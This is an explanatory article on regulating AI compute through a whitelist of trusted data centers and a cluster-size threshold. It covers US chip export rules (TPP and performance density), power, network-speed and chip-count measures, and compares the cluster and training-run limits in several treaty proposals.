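# A whitelist of trusted data centers and a computing density threshold as ways to regulate access to AI compute

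## What are a trusted data center whitelist and a computing density threshold?

A trusted data center whitelist and a computing density threshold are two tools for regulating compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. The whitelist is a register of data center operators that an authority has approved in advance to hold large amounts of compute. The density threshold limits how much compute anyone else may gather in one place. Under the two together, anyone may run AI chips (processors specialised for AI work) up to the threshold, but only listed operators may exceed it.

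*Article V* of one draft AI treaty contains a very similar proposal. It would place every group of interconnected AI chips above a small size, and the vast majority of AI chips overall, in monitored facilities.

Neither tool is much use alone. Without a threshold, either every owner of a single AI chip must apply for a place on the whitelist, including a university lab with one server, or nobody can tell who is breaking the law by staying off it. A threshold with no whitelist bans all large-scale AI computing, which includes running finished models for users (inference) as well as training new ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that most AI compute goes to inference and cites an older estimate from Amazon's cloud business that put the share at 90%. A popular model needs thousands of chips to answer its users, so a threshold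 without exemptions would shut down services that are already running.

So the whitelist needs a threshold that determines who must be on it, and the cap needs an exemption for approved large users. The lower the threshold, the longer the whitelist. A regulator would deal with a small number of very large companies if the threshold were 100,000 chips, but might have to vet hospitals, start-ups and physics departments if it were sixteen.

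Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, state the general principle behind such rules, which is that any computing capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks. Applied to a whitelist, these are preventing listed sites from misusing their chips, ensuring that new chips go to listed sites, and finding the chips that are already elsewhere.

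### Where the names come from

Neither name has a known author or founding document. They describe a family of proposals, and the members mostly use words of their own. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, set out a plan for halting AI training above a chosen amount of compute, and use neither name. Their nearest phrase to a whitelist is "authorized actors", who could run data-center-scale clusters above a preset threshold. "Compute density" does turn up once in their text, but there it is a test of whether a single chip counts as high-performance. (US export rules have a similar measure, performance density, which also describes a chip and not a building.)

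AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026, closely resembles this approach in substance. The United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Data centers that host AI chips would have to register with the government and accept inspection, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan. According to a short second-hand summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan calls its audited locations "whitesites", a term close to "whitelist" in sound and meaning.

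Proposals for international AI agreements often include parts of the combined rule but rarely all of it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and four would require developers to get an authority's approval before training. Only one would gather chips into monitored facilities.

### Units and scale

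A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one task. FLOP measures the total number of arithmetic operations performed, and FLOP/s measures how many a chip or cluster performs per second. They differ in the same way as miles and miles per hour.

"Compute threshold" can mean a limit on the total computation used to train a model or on the computing power of hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) discusses the first kind, which is measured in FLOP and determines which finished or planned models fall under legal duties. A density threshold is the second kind, and it applies regardless of what the hardware is running. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, no longer in force, had a training compute threshold and something like a density threshold. As Sastry and colleagues describe it, developers had to notify the government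 about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Owners had to report any cluster in a single data center that could exceed 10^20 operations per second and whose chips had links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order did not require owners to get permission, so it did not create a whitelist.

New chips are faster than old ones, so a limit on the number of chips allows more computing power with each new generation. Many proposals count in H100-equivalents instead. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and one H100-equivalent is about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. A chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three H100-equivalents.

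The table below gives a sense of scale. It uses the price of $40,000 per H100 quoted by Astral Codex Ten and the power draw of 10.2 kilowatts that Sastry and colleagues give for an eight-chip server. The last column assumes that the chips run at half their rated speed.

| H100 chips | Cost of the chips | Power, before cooling | Combined speed | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $640,000 | 20 kilowatts | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | about 400 years |
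| 1,000 | $40 million | 1.3 megawatts | 10^18 FLOP/s | about 6 years |
| 100,000 | $4 billion | 130 megawatts | 10^20 FLOP/s | about 23 days |

Sixteen chips make up two servers, which would fit in a back room. A hundred thousand chips meet the 2023 order's threshold for a computing cluster and need a site of more than 100 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centers of that size class in 2023. They also say that dozens of megawatts would supply tens of thousands of American homes, so each chip uses very roughly as much power as one home.

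### Why regulate compute at all?

AI development depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues give what has become the standard two-part argument for regulating the chips. First, compute matters a great deal. The amount used in notable training runs doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, and basic measures of performance have improved fairly predictably as developers used more of it. Second, four properties make compute unusually governable.

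Large amounts of AI compute are detectable because frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need permits and a power connection. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the case for Plan A, puts about 99% of AI-relevant compute in large data centers that their owners could declare. If that is right, a fairly short whitelist would cover nearly everything. But the figure describes where chips are while no law penalises size, and a threshold would give any owner who dislikes inspection a reason to stay just below it. Sastry and colleagues also caution that an operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that seeing a data center does not reveal what its machines are computing. Finding that out requires reports from the operator,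 which could be a condition of being on the whitelist.

Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Nobody can cut off access to a published algorithm this way. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Excludability is the property that matters most for a whitelist, because approval is worth having only if the regulator can withhold compute from those it hasn't approved.

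The density threshold relies more on compute being quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, memory capacity and communication bandwidth. Talent is harder to quantify. Citation counts are a poor measure of researchers, though they are about the best available.

Finally, very few firms make the hardware. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A regulator can therefore track new chips from the few factories that make them, which is much easier than finding the chips after they have spread.

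This argument supports regulating large clusters more strongly than small ones. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures at a superhuman level after training with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would also catch every harmless one. They advise regulators to leave small-scale compute alone, which is an argument for having a threshold.

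They also point out that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability, which affects every later choice of threshold. This may not matter much if the concern is the most capable models at any given time, because their developers will probably still need the biggest clusters. But if the concern is a fixed level of danger, the cluster needed to reach it gets smaller every year, so a fixed threshold gradually stops working.

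This case also calls for some care because several of the nineteen people behind the 2024 paper worked at OpenAI. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this themselves and call suspicion about it healthy. Big incumbents may benefit from licences for large-scale compute, and Sastry and colleagues record the objection that licensing could create barriers to competition and enable regulatory capture. These concerns affect how much weight to give the step from "compute is governable" to "governments should license it", but not the four properties, which anyone can check.

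### Denial and oversight

A whitelist and a threshold can each be used for denial, which means keeping advanced chips from a rival state, or for oversight, which means making sure that nobody trains a dangerous AI system unobserved. The rules look quite different depending on the purpose.

American export policy is the main example of denial. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a January 2025 rule that sorted countries into tiers and excluded China altogether. The policy also uses approved lists. The Commerce Department extended its validated end user program, which clears foreign recipients in advance, to data centers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* refers to building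 a "trusted ecosystem".

Proposals for oversight focus on how dangerous a training run is, regardless of who carries it out. Al Ramiah and colleagues would stop any run above the limit. Plan A would bind both American and Chinese companies. Each country would regulate its own firms, and the others would verify that it did.

Whose chips the rule covers depends on its purpose. A government that wants to deny compute to other countries can exempt its own companies, which it usually wants to grow. If the purpose is oversight, a secret training run in Texas is as serious as one in Shenzhen, so the whitelist would fail if it exempted domestic firms.

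What an inspector looks for also depends on whether the goal is denial or oversight. For denial, an inspector checks who owns the chips, where they are and whether anyone has resold them. An operator that passes can then run more or less what it likes. Oversight requires some knowledge of the computation itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such schemes, finds that the international proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the quality a regulator would need, including on-chip metering of compute and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

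The natural unit of the threshold also depends on whether the goal is denial or oversight. Denial is about a country's total compute, and only oversight gives regulators a strong reason to care about density itself. *New AI Chip Export Policy*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), examines a 2026 US rule that would cap sales to China of the H200, a successor to the H100, at around one million chips. CFR estimates that those chips would raise China's overall capacity in 2026 by 250% compared with reliance on Chinese chips alone, which is the important figure for denial. CFR also observes that a million H200s would be enough to build the largest AI data center in the world. This is the alarming part for oversight, because a million chips in one building would pose a much bigger problem than a million spread across a thousand unconnected buildings.

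Leaks also affect denial and oversight differently. Smuggling ten thousand chips to a rival state only slightly weakens a policy of denial, but if those chips form one hidden cluster above the threshold, oversight has failed at its only purpose.

Some proposals combine denying access to chips with oversight. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would in effect whitelist states instead of operators. A state could import advanced chips only after an international agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI. Denying chips to uncertified states is meant to get them to accept oversight.

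But the two purposes can work against each other. Oversight relies on the concentrated supply chain, because inspectors can only track chips from factories that cooperate, while denial gives the excluded state a strong reason to build its own factories. Sastry and colleagues report a concern that export controls were speeding up China's progress towards an independent chip industry, and the reply that China was working towards one long before October 2022. If the concern is right, each year of successful denial increases the number of chips that a future oversight regime will not have tracked from the factory.

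## What exactly would a density threshold measure?

The most useful quantity to measure for a data center is the total performance of all the chips that can work together, however far apart they are. The term "density threshold" suggests a limit on compute per square metre of floor, which would be a bad rule because density is a poor test for a building, though it is a good test for a single chip.

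A regulator has six main candidates to choose from.

| Measure | What it tracks | Who can measure it | How to get round it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance density of a chip | How much performance the designer gets from each bit of silicon | The chip's designer | Add silicon, or make very small chips | Ordinary chips start to exceed it |
| Memory bandwidth per area | How fast the memory can feed a processor | The memory maker | Use more memory of a slower kind | Ordinary memory starts to exceed it |
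| Chips or FLOP/s per site | How much the site can compute | An inspector, with sales records | Split the cluster between sites or owners | A chip count loosens as chips get faster, and both loosen as algorithms improve |
| Power per rack | How tightly the operator has packed the servers | An inspector inside the building | Put fewer servers in each rack | Ordinary servers start to exceed it |
| Power per site | The rough size of the site | The electricity company | Generate power privately, or split the site | It loosens as chips do more work per watt |
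| Network speed between chips | Whether the chips can train one model together | An inspector who checks cables and switches | Train in a way that needs less communication | It loosens as those training methods improve |

### The density of a chip

The best-developed density test is in US export law. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, uses two numbers to determine whether a chip is restricted. Total processing performance (TPP) measures the speed of the whole chip. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres.

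The formula for TPP is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up most of the computation in AI models. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers. Many AI chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length stops a chip from looking twice as powerful because its maker quotes the 8-bit speed. In the rule's example, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 could perform either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

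An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that roughly agrees: 12 million TPP, the limit in a later US rule, equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each. The H100's silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

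The 2023 rule has two tiers, and a chip can enter either tier in two ways.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Exporters needed a licence to ship upper-tier data center chips to a long list of countries. For lower-tier chips, they could instead notify the agency before shipping to China and go ahead if the agency did not object.

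A limit on TPP alone would be easy to beat, because a designer could split a powerful chip into several weaker ones and the buyer could wire them together again. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives this workaround as its reason for adding the density test. Here is what happens to an H100 if a designer divides it into equal parts.

| Number of parts | TPP of each | Area of each (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
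|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Over the 4,800 TPP line |
| 4 | 3,950 | 204 | 19.4 | Under the TPP line, but over the density line |
| 9 | 1,756 | 90 | 19.4 | Under the TPP line, but over the density line |
| 10 | 1,580 | 81 | 19.4 | Restricted by neither test |

Cutting the chip divides its performance and its area by the same number, so the density stays the same. The rule stops covering the parts only when there are ten of them, because each then falls below the floor of 1,600 TPP. The floor keeps the rule from restricting tiny chips that happen to be efficient. It also leaves a gap, but not a very attractive one, because a buyer who wanted the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would need 100,000 of these small chips and would lose performance to the extra communication between them.

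A designer could also lower a chip's density by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but this is expensive. A chip just under the 4,800 TPP line needs more than 811 square millimetres to get below the 5.92 density threshold, which is nearly the whole area of an H100 for less than a third of its performance. It would still fall in the lower tier, and escaping that would take about 3,000 square millimetres. The designer cannot pad the chip with cheap silicon from an older factory, because the rule counts only logic silicon with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that modern processes produce.

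A chipmaker could more easily avoid the density limit by changing how it markets a chip. The rule exempts any chip below 4,800 TPP that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers. A quarter of an H100 sold as a gaming graphics card might therefore be exempt, even though its density is more than three times the limit. The limits are fixed while consumer chips keep improving, and the agency says it created the exemption to avoid restricting more and more of them over time.

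The 2023 rule takes a chip's speed from the manufacturer's published claims, which a factory making chips for an outside designer may never see. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) keeps the TPP and density figures but adds a second test for factories and packaging firms. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is in the upper tier unless they can show otherwise. One way is to produce a data sheet from an approved designer, and another is to attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, that ceiling is scheduled to rise to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

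A factory can estimate a chip's transistor count from its silicon area and manufacturing process, without knowing what the chip is for. But the count is a total, so cutting the chip into smaller ones would again be a way around the limit. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so a quarter of one has about 20 billion. The factory could rebut the presumption for the quarter-size chip, even though that chip would still exceed the density limit.

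### Memory bandwidth

TPP is a theoretical peak, and a processor reaches it only if data arrives fast enough. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, in gigabytes per second. It matters most when a trained model is answering users. To produce each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, a chip running a typical language model has to read all the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters take up 100 gigabytes, a chip with a bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second can read them 65 times a second, so it can produce at most 65 tokens a second for that user. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would not raise that limit.

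TPP does not measure memory performance. TechCrunch's figure of 750 chips is the same for the H100 and the H200, although the H200's main improvement over the H100 is its memory. So when the US government relaxed its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026, it limited memory bandwidth as well as TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they had a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is a computer's working memory, and the law firm Pillsbury explains total DRAM bandwidth as the combined bandwidth between the chip and all its DRAM.

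A density threshold can also apply to memory bandwidth. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, a summary of the later rules, gives the limit as 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A memory stack with an area of 100 square millimetres would reach that limit at 200 gigabytes per second. As with processors, buyers can't avoid the limit by ordering smaller pieces. They could instead surround the processor with a larger amount of slower memory, but this takes up space and may still not supply data fast enough.

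A memory limit is useful for export controls because few companies make the memory and the authority can act before the memory reaches a processor. The limit would add much less to a threshold for data centers, because an inspector who knows the model of each chip in a building already knows each chip's memory bandwidth.

### Why density does not carry over to buildings

The appeal of the density test is that a chip's computing density doesn't depend on how many other chips it is connected to. An exporter doesn't control how many chips the buyer will later connect. The TPP formula adds up all the processing units on one integrated circuit, but it doesn't add across circuits. Density is a stand-in for the total computing power of the connected chips, which nobody can calculate at the time of sale.

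A data center inspector doesn't have this problem, because the chips are already installed. The inspector can count them, then trace the cables to other connected chips and add those to the total. Measuring density instead would discard this total, which is the number that matters.

Suppose a government required approval for more than three H100s per square metre of floor. A university with one rack of sixteen H100s, taking up 2.5 square metres with the space around it, would have 6.4 per square metre and would need approval. A company with 100,000 H100s in buildings covering 100,000 square metres would have one of the largest clusters in the world, but it wouldn't need approval because it would have only one H100 per square metre.

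The company could also lower its density as much as it liked by moving the racks further apart, though this would slow the cluster slightly. *Density choices for AI training are increasingly complex* (2025), from Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, explains that tightly packed processors exchange data over shorter distances and through fewer switches. This saves only nanoseconds each time, but the savings add up on hardware worth millions of dollars. Light takes about five nanoseconds to travel a metre through optical fibre, so if the operator doubled the size of a hall and added twenty metres to a cable, each signal would arrive a tenth of a microsecond later. The processors would still work as a single cluster.

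A limit on computing power per unit of floor area would mostly encourage companies to build bigger warehouses, because they could comply by spreading the same chips over more floor. Lowering the density of a chip in the same way would require a larger chip, made from some of the most expensive silicon in the world.

### Power and cooling

Power is a more serious candidate. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves as heat, so an operator who packs chips tightly needs heavy wiring and strong cooling, which are hard to hide from an inspector. A US bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), uses wiring and cooling to define an AI data center. It would halt the construction and upgrading of such data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the buildings' effects on their neighbours. The bill contains no whitelist, but it needs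 a legal test for which buildings it covers.

Section 3(a) gives two alternative tests. A facility counts if it is used "for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale", and the bill attaches no number to "at scale". It also counts, whatever it is used for, if it meets both of these conditions:

- its maximum rated power or total peak load is above 20 megawatts
- its design or equipment allows it to deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack, or to cool hardware with liquid, either by piping the liquid to individual components or by submerging them.

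A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20 megawatts would run about 15,700 H100s, or somewhat fewer after allowing for cooling power. Two of these servers draw 20.4 kilowatts, so a rack with sixteen H100s is just over the per-rack limit.

Combining density with a 20-megawatt minimum avoids the worst mistake of a floor-area rule. The university's single rack is dense enough to count but far below 20 megawatts, so it is exempt. The test is also based on what the building can deliver, not what it is using today, so an operator can't get under the threshold by running the chips slowly during an inspection.

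The density condition is easy to avoid. An operator could put one H100 server in each rack, wire the racks for less than 20 kilowatts and cool them with air. A 100-megawatt building arranged like this could hold up to 78,000 H100s and would not meet the second condition. The operator would need twice as many racks and longer cables, but might accept that to escape a moratorium. Whether the bill covered the building would then depend on the phrase AI "at scale", which the bill does not quantify and lawyers could dispute for a long time.

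The numbers also cover some buildings that have nothing to do with AI, such as one housing a liquid-cooled supercomputer that forecasts the weather and draws more than 20 megawatts. This may be intentional in a moratorium partly about electricity bills and local pollution, but it would be an error in a threshold meant to find AI clusters. The operator would then need a way to show that the machine contained few AI chips.

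Total power per site works better than power per rack, mostly because outsiders can measure it. The electricity company knows the size of the connection it supplied. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia will require data centers to disclose both their power use and their imports of graphics processors. A regulator could compare the two figures. A company that generates its own electricity is harder to check, since it has no utility bill.

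The main weakness of a limit in megawatts is that it limits electricity rather than computation. A 20-megawatt site holds 15,700 H100s. If the next generation of chips does twice as much computation per watt, the same site will provide about 31,000 H100-equivalents. If efficiency doubled every two years, then after six years an unchanged 20-megawatt limit would permit about 125,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than a 130-megawatt site full of H100s provides.

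Power is therefore useful for finding sites to investigate, but it is a poor unit for the threshold unless someone keeps lowering the limit.

### Counting connected chips

The straightforward alternative is to count the chips and weight each one by its performance. The threshold can be in FLOP/s, H100-equivalents or TPP, and for most purposes the choice matters little. One advantage of TPP is that its legal definition already accounts for bit length. An inspector can check the operator's chip inventory against factory and sales records.

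Unlike a limit in megawatts, a limit in FLOP/s or TPP does not loosen as chips improve, but it does loosen as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a cluster three years from now could do what requires a cluster sixteen times as fast today. Better algorithms would loosen a limit in any of the six measures, so this is no reason to prefer a different one. The article recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it.

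The hard part is deciding which chips to add together. If the law counts each building separately, an operator can stay under the threshold by putting half the chips across the street. The Sanders bill therefore combines equipment on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" if one entity owns, operates or controls it. That wording most naturally refers to land and buildings, so two halls on one campus would count together, but two halls in different states probably would not, even if their owner uses both to train one model.

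That gap matters because companies can train across long distances. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers whether inspectors could ignore data centers with only a few AI chips. It warns that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, and twenty such sites would have as many chips as the 100,000-chip cluster that a regulator would most want to find. Developers now prefer a few very large sites, but a limit on size could change that. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers if a well-resourced government is trying to cheat. Scher and Thiergart would also put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for buildings.

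US export law now counts the compute of linked data centers together, even when they are in different places. The November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million TPP applies to one data center or to "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm Katten, describes linked data centers as sites with digital links that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole.

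This definition is much closer to what a density threshold needs than a test based on adjoining land, but it may be too broad. Cloud companies routinely copy data between cities so that a fire in one building doesn't destroy it, and they move customers' work to whichever site is least busy. Neither practice means that the sites could train a model together. If a threshold for whole clusters applied the definition literally, it might treat a company's entire network of small sites as one large cluster.

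### Network speed

A cluster differs from a collection of unrelated servers in how fast its chips can exchange data. During training, each group of chips works on part of the data and calculates corrections, called gradients, to the model's parameters. The groups then have to combine their gradients before they continue. A chatbot answering questions sends out text, which is tiny compared with the gradients.

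If a model has 100 billion parameters and each correction takes two bytes, each group sends out 200 gigabytes after every step in the simplest arrangement. This takes 16 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second, the speed above which President Biden's 2023 order counted chips as part of a cluster. Over a link of 10 megabits per second, it would take about 44 hours. The slow link could still serve a thousand people at once, because sending each of them fifty tokens a second takes less than 2 megabits per second in total. Network speed can therefore distinguish a site able to take part in a large training run from one with identical chips that is suited only to answering users. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips one of the more promising ways to keep a site out of large training runs.

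An inspector can measure the capacity of a link by looking at the cables, ports and switches. Software settings are much weaker evidence, because an operator can change them after the inspector leaves. Even a sound measurement shows only how the link could be used with today's training methods. Developers can design a training run so that groups of chips work alone for longer before they combine their results. If the groups exchanged corrections once every 500 steps instead of after each one, the 44 hours would average out to about five minutes per step. That is still slow, but compressing the corrections would reduce it further.

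The first US chip controls, in October 2022, restricted chips based partly on the speed of their connections to other chips. The October 2023 rule removed that test and added performance density (National Law Review, 2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security explained at the time that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. This is what one would expect if designers can comply by slowing the connections without changing the processor.

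A regulator could avoid the problem by ignoring link speed and counting every chip under common control. But a company with fifty chips in each of a hundred cities would then count as a 5,000-chip cluster, even if each site only served local users. And two companies with no common owner could each stay just below the threshold, connect their clusters and train a model together, unless the law also counted chips working on the same task as one cluster.

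## How low must the threshold be to count as safe?

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous AI system, so every proposed threshold is partly a guess. The strictest plan would supervise any cluster of more than 16 H100s, while a more lenient one would exempt clusters of up to 1,000.

### The proposed limits

The limit of 16 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and runs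 between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets higher limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would require a licence for anything above 10^17 FLOP/s and ban anything above 10^19 FLOP/s.

Anthony Aguirre's limits are ten times higher again. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes that companies report their computing from 10^18 FLOP/s upwards and that governments impose a hard cap at 10^20 FLOP/s. He adds in the essay's *Appendixes* that a tightly connected cluster above 10^18 FLOP/s should need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing.

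| Proposal | Clusters supervised above | Clusters banned above | Training runs supervised above | Training runs banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No limit if monitored | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |

These conversions use the H100's 16-bit speed. At 8 bits, 10^17 FLOP/s would be 50 H100s instead of 100. Koopmanschap and Barten list no precision for *A Narrow Path*, so either count could be right.

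Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. The H100 figure implies 16-bit arithmetic, but at 16 bits a B200 is only a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the limit would allow more than 400 B200s. The figure of 100 fits only 4-bit arithmetic. Stating the limit in TPP would avoid this ambiguity. Aguirre's lower limit would be 16 million TPP, not far from the 12 million in the November 2026 US rule.

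His upper limit is also unlike the other numbers in its column because it caps how fast an AI system may run. The size of the building matters only indirectly, so a company might lawfully own more than 100,000 H100s if it used them for several separate systems.

Older treaty proposals mostly limited training runs, and their thresholds varied just as much. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes one by Bilge that would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil proposed reserving all training above 10^24 FLOP for a multinational consortium. Miotti's two plans, written with different colleagues, start restricting training at thresholds a factor of ten apart.

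### How long a small cluster would take

A cluster of any size can eventually perform any number of operations. What a density threshold controls is how long that takes.

Sixteen H100s have a combined speed of 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve half of this speed, or 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. They would then perform 10^22 operations in 1.25 million seconds, about two weeks. The table gives the same calculation for other clusters. Its last column is for a training run roughly the size of the one that produced Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025.

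| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 weeks | 4 years | 1,980 years |
| 100 H100s | 2.3 days | 8 months | 317 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 6 hours | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 4 months |

Many developers now train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve all these times. The notes to *Article V* on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, use 8-bit arithmetic for the same sixteen-chip limit. They give training times of 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24 FLOP.

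A proposal with limits on both clusters and training runs can fail if a cluster below the first limit can reach the second in a practical amount of time. Under Aguirre's plan, a cluster just below 1,000 H100s escapes the extra verification but could reach 10^25 FLOP, the point at which a training run becomes reportable, in about eight months. Its owners would still have to report the run, but the regulator would be relying on their honesty. Under *A Narrow Path*, a cluster just below 100 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

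Six years is much longer than any normal training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic. A developer can usually do better by waiting for improved chips and methods and then starting a shorter run. In nine months, sixteen H100s would perform about 2 × 10^23 operations at 16 bits, or 4 × 10^23 at 8 bits, both below MIRI's ban at 10^24.

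But this reassurance is weaker under an effective treaty. If governments had frozen progress in chips and methods, a cheat would gain nothing by waiting for better ones and might as well run sixteen chips for four years.

### Is 16 too strict?

The 1,980 years in the table make a limit of sixteen H100s look far too strict. Companies have already completed training runs of around 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe. If it is enough to keep an unmonitored cluster from repeating such a run for fifty years, and algorithms become ten times more efficient, the limit could be about 64 H100s.

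MIRI wants to ban much smaller runs, starting at 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the Grok 4 figure. A cluster of 64 H100s would reach that in a year, or in six months with 8-bit arithmetic, so it could break the ban within the length of an ordinary training run.

This moves the disagreement to the threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which is lower than the compute used to train several models already in use. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would affect many companies besides the largest ones. MIRI chose the threshold because nobody can say how many operations would produce a dangerous model, not because it believes models of this size are dangerous today.

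Developers usually forecast a model's performance with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and how well a model predicts text. These don't help much in predicting when a model becomes dangerous, because a regulator would have to know how well a model must predict text before it can, say, do AI research without human help. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

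That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't justify 10^24 in particular, since it would also support 10^23 or 10^25. MIRI says that it isn't committed to the exact figure, and that a limit set too low would deprive the world of a great deal of useful AI.

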